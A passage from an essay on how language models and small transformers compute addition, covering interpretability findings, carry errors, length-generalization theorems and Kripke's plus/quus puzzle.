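and adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, apart from full turns. $T$ is the circle's period. On a circle with period 10, all the numbers that end in 2 stand at the same place, so a position there gives the last digit.

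*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that language models rely on repeating features of this sort. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe how Llama-3.1-8B adds with six circles. For 18 + 4 = 22, the positions are:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum | Numbers below 100 at the sum's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
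| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 |

The last circle alone could identify any number below 100, but 22 and 23 are less than four degrees apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that deal with odd and even, the model's probabilities shifted from the right answer towards its neighbours.

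They traced this method to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Each neuron belongs to a group that handles one period. One can think of its contribution as an arrow on that circle, with a length that depends on the two numbers. The arrows of a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum. Accuracy on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 fell from 95% to 24% when they switched off these 28 neurons, but only to 86% when they instead switched off all the other neurons in that part of the layer.

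The same neurons add months. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary sum, which made the model answer 14. They did the same with questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these tests, the copied state produced the right total (30 for the October question). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, which is the kind of failure the execution account describes.

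Nikankin and colleagues see unrelated heuristics where Feucht and colleagues see a method, although both groups studied closely related models. A neuron that responds to every tenth number looks like an isolated shortcut on its own, but it could belong to a group that works out the last digit of every sum, which would make it part of a procedure that treats all pairs of numbers alike. The circles may not be the whole procedure, though. To change the model's answer through them, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that other parts of the model also influenced the answer. Nikankin and colleagues likewise regard the repeating features as one part of a larger mechanism.

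In 2025, researchers traced a related mixture of methods in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 and a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The 9 in 95 comes from the rough estimate, so the model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units.

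The part of the model that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the year of publication, 1959 + 36, had to end in 5. The model had learned a fact about last digits that it could use in very different settings.

### From small sums to long ones

All six of Llama's periods divide evenly into 100, so 22, 122 and 222 have the same position on all six circles. The circles alone therefore compute addition modulo 100. A network with only these circles would compute a quus-like function, getting every sum below 100 right and every sum of 100 or more wrong.

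Feucht and colleagues saw a sign of this when they copied the state for "six months after August" into a sum. The model's probability for 114 rose along with its probability for 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it adds months, since those totals are always small. Something else has to supply the hundreds in ordinary sums, and they think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

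A longer period would help only up to a point, because a model with three-digit tokens receives 734,812 as 734 and 812 and has to add token by token, much as people add column by column. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) points out that each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. Models trained from scratch on such sums developed circular features. When the whole answer fitted into one token, models developed these features only with some training algorithms.

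Circles suit this task because a position on a circle is a remainder. But a remainder doesn't show whether the total reached 1,000, which determines the carry into the group to the left. In 734,812 + 291,405, the last three digits come from 812 + 405 = 1,217, which leaves 217 and a carry of 1. The front part is 734 + 291 + 1 = 1,026. A model that did both sums correctly but lost the carry would answer 1,025,217 instead of 1,026,217. So even if the method is exact for every group of three digits, it extends to longer numbers only if the model can also match the groups and carry between them.

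Claude's method for 36 + 59 would be even harder to extend to longer sums without changes. The last digits narrow the answer to one number in ten, so the estimate must be within about five of the total to identify the right one. That allows an error of about 5% when the total is 95, but only about five parts in a million when it is 1,026,217.

### Networks that carry

Small networks trained only on addition can learn a method closer to the one taught in school. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Quirke and Barez, describes one such network's procedure as a short program. For each digit of the answer, the network checks whether the next column to the right totals 10 or more. If that column totals exactly 9, the network also checks whether the column to its right totals 10 or more, but it checks no columns beyond that.

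This is enough for most random sums, but not for 14,446 + 25,555. The units make 11, and the carry must pass through the tens and the hundreds, which both total 9, to reach the thousands. To decide whether to carry into the thousands, the program checks only the hundreds and the tens. Neither totals 10, so it adds no carry and gets 39,001 instead of 40,001. About one in a hundred random five-digit sums has a carry that travels this far. A network that followed this program exactly would have a bug by Brown and VanLehn's standard, because we could predict which sums it would get wrong and what it would write.

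Quirke and colleagues' early models failed on long chains of carries, but the team later found networks with a fuller mechanism. These networks first record which columns produce a carry on their own, then compute the effect of any chain when they produce the answer. When the researchers changed only the carry that decided a digit, that digit changed and no others did, which is good evidence that the network was using that carry. They found the same arrangement in networks for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits. But the networks for 8 digits resolved the carry later than those for 5 or 6, and at 10 to 13 digits the internal difference between "carry" and "no carry" became smaller.

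Kruthoff compares a small two-layer network to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. An engineer can handle longer numbers by connecting more full adders in a row. The network can't handle them by repeating a unit, because it adds one column and collects information about others at the same time.

General language models also show signs of carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recover the sums of single columns and whether they produced a carry. However, the probe that Barman and colleagues used on a smaller Llama could barely find the sum's last digit. A probe can show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to answer.

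*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models write sums from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. In its example, 147 + 255, the hundreds add to 3 and the tens add to 9, so the answer begins with 4 only if the units carry. They do, making it 402, but the units are two digits ahead, beyond what the model checks. With two random numbers, whether a column carries depends on the column to its right one time in ten. With four numbers, the carry from the right can be as large as 3, so this happens three times in ten. This fits the paper's finding that the strategy becomes unreliable as more numbers are added at once.

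### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar digits

Researchers can also test whether a model follows a rule by looking only at its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 to add two numbers with up to 20 digits. They reasoned that a model that had the rule should do equally well on A + B and B + A, should still be able to add when other symbols replace the digits, and should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. The models failed all three tests, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of following a rule.

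The evidence from swapping the numbers is weaker than it looks, because a careless person who knew how to add would produce similar figures. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of all the sums right. In 50,000 pairs, it got one order right and the other wrong in about 4,000 to 7,400 cases, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers. If its mistakes on A + B were unrelated to its mistakes on B + A, we would expect it to get the first order right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 of the pairs, or about 7,000.

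Llama-3.3-70B's results are harder to explain as occasional slips. For 1,771 pairs, the difference between the two orders appeared in all ten attempts, even though the settings allowed the model's answers to vary. The order of the numbers must have affected how the model added them.

For the symbol test, the researchers assigned each digit an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7, and used ten such codes. Accuracy collapsed:

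| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |

These models' skill at adding evidently depends on the familiar digits. We would expect this if they had neurons for particular numbers, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is of little use when the question contains no numerals. But the test also requires the model to translate the symbols. A person who had to do this in her head would make many mistakes, and we would still think she could add.

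Models trained to write out long reasoning lost less accuracy with new symbols. Yan and colleagues had another language model judge whether each solution added the columns correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 20% to almost zero with the new symbols, while the score of a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fell only from 46% to 40%. The score of an early Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on still fell from 89% to 20%. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a similar test of whether sums are harder for reasoning models when the symbols already have a meaning. Each prompt in that test uses a new code.

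Extra training on ordinary sums raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 83% to 97%, but the model then got none of the symbolic sums right. Reminding models of the rules didn't help either. The same model scored 74% on handling carries with no help, and 38% to 55% when the prompt contained the principles of addition and some examples. When it explained its approach first, it scored 72%. Barman and colleagues saw a similar drop in most models when they supplied a rule to follow.

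In the third test, many models did worse at 4 to 6 digits and then better at 8 to 10. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths. But the cause may simply be that the way a model splits a number into tokens changes with the number's length.

### Long sums in models from 2025

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition of longer numbers in seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the results may not hold for current models. Each model got 100 random sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits and was told to write just the answer. The researchers don't report how much hidden reasoning the models did first. They tried other prompts, but none worked significantly better.

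Without a tool, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better than smaller ones. Some models wrote far too many digits, occasionally thousands. Zhou and colleagues' small networks similarly failed to identify where the sum ended.

Most of the wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as though one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the column to its right totalled exactly 9 or 10. For example, the units in 11 + 19 total 10, so a model that missed the carry would give an answer in the twenties instead of 30. The two patterns account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63%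 of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

The misalignments seem to come from how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to use groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to receive each digit as a separate token, usually shifted it by one. These shifts are each one token long, which supports McLeish and colleagues' view that matching up the digits is a separate difficulty from adding them.

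The close carry errors looked largely random, as though a model had the same small chance of getting each close carry wrong. About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has around 15. With a 5% chance of error on each, a model would get 46% of such sums right. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error. The counts were often near what independent errors would produce, though several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

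So the accuracy of these models declines as the execution account predicts, through small independent errors that accumulate. But the errors also suggest that the models aren't executing the school method. Someone who has worked out a column's exact total can tell 9 from 10 as easily as 4 from 17. A model that estimates whether the total is large enough to carry would go wrong mainly near the boundary between 9 and 10. So would a model that looks only one column ahead, because in about half of the close carries the digits add up to 9, and the carry then depends on columns further to the right.

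Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program and reported the result. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the program's output.

### Explaining, calculating and using a calculator

When asked how it got 95 for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Researchers traced the computation and found the same two paths as before, one for rough size and one for last digits. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which taught it nothing about its own method. Its ability to describe carrying is therefore poor evidence that it carries. A model might also have a carrying mechanism that it never describes.

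People misreport their methods too. A woman who remembers that 36 + 59 is 95 may say that she carried the 1, because that is how she would justify the answer. If someone doubts the answer, she can do the sum by the method she described. A language model can often do the same in writing, where it can use each step in the next one. A person's or model's explanation may be wrong about how they got the answer and still be a reliable guide to what they could do next.

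Even if a model adds by heuristics, its answers can be exact. There are only a hundred pairs of last digits, so a model can learn the last digit of the sum for every pair. Combined with a good enough estimate of the total, this determines the answer to every two-digit sum. Testing the model's answers in that range therefore can't distinguish this method from carrying. On longer sums, the model may fail, or it may use another method.

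The circles raise a similar problem for the other-function account. Alone, they compute a function that matches addition only up to 99, but the model adds larger numbers correctly because other neurons compensate. A network can therefore have a quus-like part without being quus-like as a whole. A network could also fail even if every part worked perfectly on the numbers it received, for example by losing the carry between the two groups of three digits above.

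A language model that can use a calculator does not have to add the numbers itself. Python adds whole numbers of any length that fits in memory, so the model will give the right sum if it passes in the right numbers and copies the result correctly, whatever it would have answered without the tool. Longer numbers give the model more chances to drop a digit while copying, but such an error would not show whether the model can carry.

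The same model may therefore give three different answers to one 60-digit sum, depending on whether it has to answer at once, can write out its working or can run a program. We have to specify which of these conditions we mean before we ask whether the model computes plus or quus.

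## What theory says about when short sums settle the rule

Any finite set of sums fits countless rules besides addition, so a network that learns to add must have some bias towards addition. That bias could be towards simplicity, since "add" looks simpler than "add, but answer 5 if a number has more than five digits". Theorists have tried to make this precise by asking which programs are short in a language suited to transformers, and how long the training examples must be before the simplest program that fits them is the right one.

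### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language whose operations are all things that a transformer layer can do. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, cut it down to a version called RASP-L, which leaves out operations that transformers can perform in theory but have trouble learning. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues whose networks added 100-digit numbers.)

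A RASP-L program can apply a function to every token separately. For each token, it can also find the tokens up to that position that meet a condition, which is roughly what attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but it can't do general arithmetic with position numbers.

The program for sorting a list takes one line:

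```
def next_token(x):
    return kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
```

Here "kqv" is the attention operation and "gt" means "greater than". For each token, the line finds all the tokens so far that are greater and returns the smallest of them. Suppose the list is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the network has just written 3. The greater tokens are 4, 12 and 7, so it writes 4 next, then 7, then 12. The program doesn't refer to the length of the list. Networks did well on lists of 50 numbers when the longest lists in their training had at least 35.

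The RASP-Generalization Conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and goes wrong elsewhere.

The last condition allows quus-like functions to exist, provided their programs are longer than the right one. The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data.

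Copying is a good test case. When every token in a list is different, the network can find the token it has just written in the original list and write the one that follows it. Networks trained on lists of up to 40 such tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly. But in a list with repeats, such as a, b, a, b, a, the token just written appears in more than one place, so finding it doesn't show what comes next. The network would need to calculate positions, and networks failed on longer lists of this kind.

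### Why addition is hard, and what a new format changes

The school method of addition breaks most of the rules of RASP-L. It loops over the columns, it starts at the right although the network has to write the leading digit first, and it requires finding each column's digits in the input. The networks that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained on sums in the usual format did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

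The index hints described earlier label each column, so the program doesn't have to calculate positions. If the network also writes the units first, the program can check the column it has just finished for a carry, much as Cho and colleagues' one-layer network seemed to do. A program for the normal digit order also exists, but it is much longer because it has to search ahead for where a chain of carries starts.

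Networks given hints could add random numbers of up to 50 digits, whether the digits were in the normal order or units first. The researchers then tested sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Most networks that worked units first got these right at 50 digits after training on more than 40, but those using the normal order failed at lengths beyond their training.

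The researchers based a remedy on the third condition of the conjecture. A program that looks only a few columns ahead for carries is wrong, but it fits nearly all random sums. To rule out this simpler program, they changed the training data to make long carry chains as common as short ones. With the same architecture and format as before, networks using the normal order then extended to the hard sums as well.

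Another of their experiments shows that what counts as simple depends on the learner. They trained a transformer to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the examples also fitted a function that ignores those five. By one popular mathematical measure of complexity, ignoring them is simpler. In RASP-L, the simplest program searches for a 0 anywhere, and an exception for the last five bits would make it longer. When tested on inputs with a 0 among those five bits, which it had never seen in training, the transformer got every one right.

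Zhou and colleagues say that their conjecture isn't fully formal and can't predict how far a network will extend a task. Finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably infeasible. The argument also risks being circular, because they considered what is hard for transformers to learn when they chose the restrictions in RASP-L. The experiment with long carries is the best answer to this worry, because they used the conjecture to guide a change that worked.

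### How much longer quus is

The difference in length between plus and quus is easy to see in an ordinary programming language. This program takes two lists of digits, with the units first and zeros added so that the lists are equally long:

```
def quus5(a, b):
    if len(a) > 5: return [5]
    carry, answer = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        total = x + y + carry
        answer.append(total % 10)
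        carry = total // 10
    return answer + [carry] if carry else answer
```

Deleting the second line turns it into a program for addition. The two programs give the same answers on sums of up to five digits, so a learner that picks the shorter one will pick addition.

The extra line is short, though, and raising the limit barely lengthens it. Changing the 5 in the test to 1,000,000,000 adds nine characters to the program and moves the departure from addition out to a billion digits. A learner biased toward short programs still ranks addition above all these versions, but this bias gives the right result early only if the right function is simple. If the target were quus with a thousand-digit limit, the learner would keep adding until it saw a sum with 1,001 digits.

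### From "eventually" to a definite length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner goes through an endless series of stages. At stage $n$ it must choose a transformer with room for $n$ tokens, and it is given the right output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among the transformers that match those outputs and work the same way wherever the problem appears in the input, it chooses one with close to the lowest complexity score. The score increases with the number of layers and attention heads, numerical precision, parameter size, and attention between distant positions.

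The theorem applies when a single "Limit Transformer", a hypothetical transformer with no limit on input length, can compute the target function at every length. This transformer may use position only in restricted ways, such as looking a few tokens back or following a repeating pattern. When this condition holds, every transformer the learner picks from some stage onwards gives the right output on all inputs that fit in its context window, including those twice as long as the longest training input.

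The proof works by elimination. The complexity scores stay below some bound, and only finitely many different algorithms score below it. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it on reaching that length. Once the learner has rejected every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. This is like requiring the sceptic to give a finite list of quus-like functions at the start.

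The theorem doesn't cover ordinary addition, because no Limit Transformer of this kind can do it. If one person has the first of two long numbers and another has the second and must write the sum, the second person needs every digit of the first number. For a thousand digits, that takes about 3,300 bits. If such a Limit Transformer could add, a message that grows only with the logarithm of the numbers' length would be enough, but a message that size is too small for long enough numbers. So the learner would have to pick more and more complex transformers as the numbers grew. Huang and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees success in some cases without proving failure in the rest. It also covers only networks with absolute position encodings or none, so it doesn't rule out success with encodings such as Abacus.

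The theory's predictions held in experiments on 17 simple sets of strings. For each set, the researchers either found a program in C-RASP, a relative of RASP built around counting, or proved that none exists. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 sets with a program and failed on the other four. C-RASP has since become the standard language for such work, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

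The theorem guarantees success "from some stage onwards" but doesn't specify the stage. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study how long the training inputs must be to guarantee success. Their learner tries programs from simplest to most complex and returns the first one that is right on every input up to a given length. No real network learns this way, but they prove that no other method can do better in the worst case.

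Short examples can settle the rule if it is a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. If the right automaton has $c$ states, examples of up to $2c - 2$ symbols are enough to identify it. An automaton for parity, which tells whether a string has an odd number of 1s, needs two states, so the learner can identify it from strings of at most two symbols.

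The same bound applies to addition if each symbol stands for a whole column, with its two digits and a proposed answer digit. An automaton can then check a sum from the right with three states: no carry, carry, and mistake found. Examples of up to four columns are enough to distinguish this automaton from any other with at most three states. Quus with a five-digit limit is ruled out because an automaton for it would need extra states to count the columns it had read.

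However, the result depends on two generous assumptions. The learner sees every string of up to four columns, over a trillion of them, with the wrong sums marked as wrong, and the digits are already lined up.

For richer kinds of program, there may be no way to calculate a sufficient length. Chen and colleagues show that this length is computable only if a computer can always determine whether two programs define the same function. This is because anyone who knew the length could compare two programs by running both on every input up to it. Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. No computer can always decide whether two of these grammars are equivalent, so a sufficient length can't be computed for them. Chen and colleagues did find sufficient lengths for C-RASP programs with one layer, and for a restricted class with two.

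### Rivals that part ways very late

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs in general, even with two layers. The same is true of transformers that don't round numbers inside attention.

The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that spell out a solution. Take $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$, where $y$ must be at least 1. The smallest solution has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$, and spelling it out takes more than 1.7 billion symbols. The program rejects every shorter string, so on those strings it matches a program that rejects everything. The two programs are related much as quus and plus are, except that the threshold is very distant and nobody had to write it into the program.

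If we could calculate from a program's size how long a string we needed to check, we could find out whether any given equation of this sort has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

If the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, as real hardware does, a computable bound does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues use an example very like quus to show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can recognize strings with at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. With 20 bits, it rejects every string with fewer than 1,048,576 of them. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives bounds for one- and two-layer transformers under different assumptions, including a limit on how abruptly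 their internal functions can change.

These are worst cases, and addition isn't necessarily one of them. Still, Yang and colleagues think they may help explain why networks that can handle somewhat longer inputs than they were trained on eventually fail. They mention an earlier study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, couldn't add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits could handle 60, but beyond a certain point extra examples made little difference.

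Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study the tradeoff between the length and number of examples for transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding. Given the sizes of two such transformers, they calculate a length $C$ such that if the two agree on all strings up to length $C$, they agree on all strings.

This is possible because one can describe the comparison between the two transformers as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times. If the transformers give different outputs on a very long string, deleting every symbol that didn't change the automaton's state leaves a short string on which their outputs also differ.

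Real training uses a sample of strings and not all of them. For $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, Henry and colleagues prove, with whatever level of confidence one chooses, a bound of the form

$$\text{error on longer strings} \leq \frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)}$$

$B$ depends on the sizes of the networks and the chosen confidence. If the alphabet has two symbols, $a(K)$ is the chance of getting at least $C$ heads in $K$ tosses of a fair coin. Suppose $C$ is 20, far smaller than a realistic value. Then $a(K)$ is about one in a million with strings of up to 20 symbols, and 56% with strings of up to 40. Doubling the maximum length therefore improves the guarantee as much as using over half a million times as many examples. If all the strings are shorter than 20 symbols, there is no guarantee.

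Addition seems to fall outside this theorem too. A machine that checks a sum column by column has to switch from "no carry" to "carry" and back, which an automaton that never returns to an earlier state can't do.

### Weights that add, and weights that training finds

It is easier to establish whether a transformer can add numbers of any length than whether it will learn to. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns programs into a transformer's parameters without training. Its addition program applies the same layer repeatedly, so longer numbers get more computation, and finds digits by relative position. The compiled network got every sum right in a test with numbers of 1 to 50 digits.

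They also removed from the program every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference to its answers on a training set. When the training set has only sums of up to three digits, the pruned program still adds numbers of any length, so these short sums use every part of the program that longer sums need.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The researchers pruned a program they had written to add correctly. They didn't search all the programs that fit three-digit sums for the shortest, so a quite different one might be shorter. They also didn't show that a network trained on such sums would find their program.

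Their work on parity suggests that it might not. They wrote three programs for it and pruned each using strings of up to 20 bits:

| Program | Method | Pruned version on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | Goes through the bits one layer at a time, using numbered places | Fails |
| Sequential, relative positions | The same, but each bit looks at its neighbour | Works at every length |
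| Sum and lookup | Counts the 1s in one layer, then looks up whether that number is odd | Fails if there are more 1s than in training |

The pruned relative program has 7 rules and the pruned lookup program has 31. If training favoured the fewest rules, networks should learn the relative program. But when Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on questions and answers in the usual way, the networks behaved like the lookup program. They handled somewhat longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than they had trained on. Training seemed to favour the method that needs the fewest layers rather than the fewest rules.

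A similar thing can happen with addition if each column needs its own entry in the network. Suppose a network with absolute positions stores, for every column, which two places hold the digits to add. Five-digit sums use five entries. A sixth entry wouldn't improve any answer in training, so a learner that minimizes the number of entries stops at five, and the function it learns adds five columns and ignores the rest.

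With relative positions and padded numbers, a single entry such as "look 21 tokens ahead" serves every column, and the network would need an additional entry to stop at the fifth. A learner with relative positions can therefore favor addition while one with absolute positions favors a quus-like function, even if both have the same examples and the same bias toward simplicity. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) states an informal theorem that fits the absolute-position case. Under this theorem, a transformer with absolute positions and unlimited training on $n$-digit sums learns to add shorter numbers perfectly but fails on longer ones.

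Searching for the smallest possible network can produce a length limit in the same way. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a transformer with only five parameters to add 10-digit numbers. The transformer got all 10,010 test sums right. Its position encoding repeats every 11 places, which suits numbers of that size, so there is little reason to expect it to add longer ones. The task required only 10-digit addition, and nothing in it rewarded a more general design.

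Training can sometimes find weights that work for sums much longer than the training examples. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a small network on two specially designed kinds of example and reports that it made no mistakes in tests with numbers of up to 1,000 digits. These tests don't prove that the network would add correctly at every length, and the training examples gave it some of the help that an encoding provides in other experiments.

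### Kripke's objection to simplicity

Kripke considered and rejected the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis. He mentioned that simplicity may be relative, since a Martian might find quus simpler than plus, but he didn't think this was the main problem with the reply. Quus might likewise be simpler for a network with a separate entry for every column.

Kripke argued that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses when we can't observe the facts directly. Physicists may prefer the simpler of two theories about electrons, but a being who could see the electrons wouldn't need simplicity to choose between them. The sceptic, however, claims that no fact settles which function a person meant. If so, simplicity can't help, because there is no fact for the simpler hypothesis to get right.

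In the theorems, by contrast, simplicity is a bias in the learner that affects which function it ends up computing. Researchers don't have to prefer the simpler hypothesis to find out whether a finished network adds six-digit numbers, because they can run the network. The learner's bias toward simple functions explains why the network came out as it did. Kripke's objection doesn't affect this explanation of the network's behaviour.

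Henry and colleagues' result partly answers the finitude objection for the networks it covers. If we know a network's size and precision, its answers on strings up to some length determine its answers on all longer ones. A finite record still fits countless functions, but the theorem assumes a limit on the network's size, which rules out any function that only a bigger network could compute.

But every one of these theorems assumes a target function and shows when the learner will match it. Ann wanted addition and Ben wanted a network that adds only the last five digits, so the same theorem can be used to show that her network will succeed and that his identical network will fail. None of the theorems explains what makes addition the target, which is what the sceptic asks about "plus".

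One could reply that simplicity helps determine what a word means, and is not just evidence of what it means. The philosopher David Lewis took roughly this view in 1983. He held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that when someone's use of a word fits several candidates, the word means the more natural one. On his view, the speaker means plus rather than quus, even if nothing else about the speaker distinguishes the two.

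If Lewis is right, Kripke was wrong to think that simplicity only helps us choose between hypotheses. But for Lewis, naturalness is a feature of the world and doesn't vary between learners. Program length in RASP-L does depend on the learner, so we can't use the theorems to decide which function is more natural. On Lewis's view, a network built so that quus had a shorter program than plus would still mean plus if its answers fitted both.
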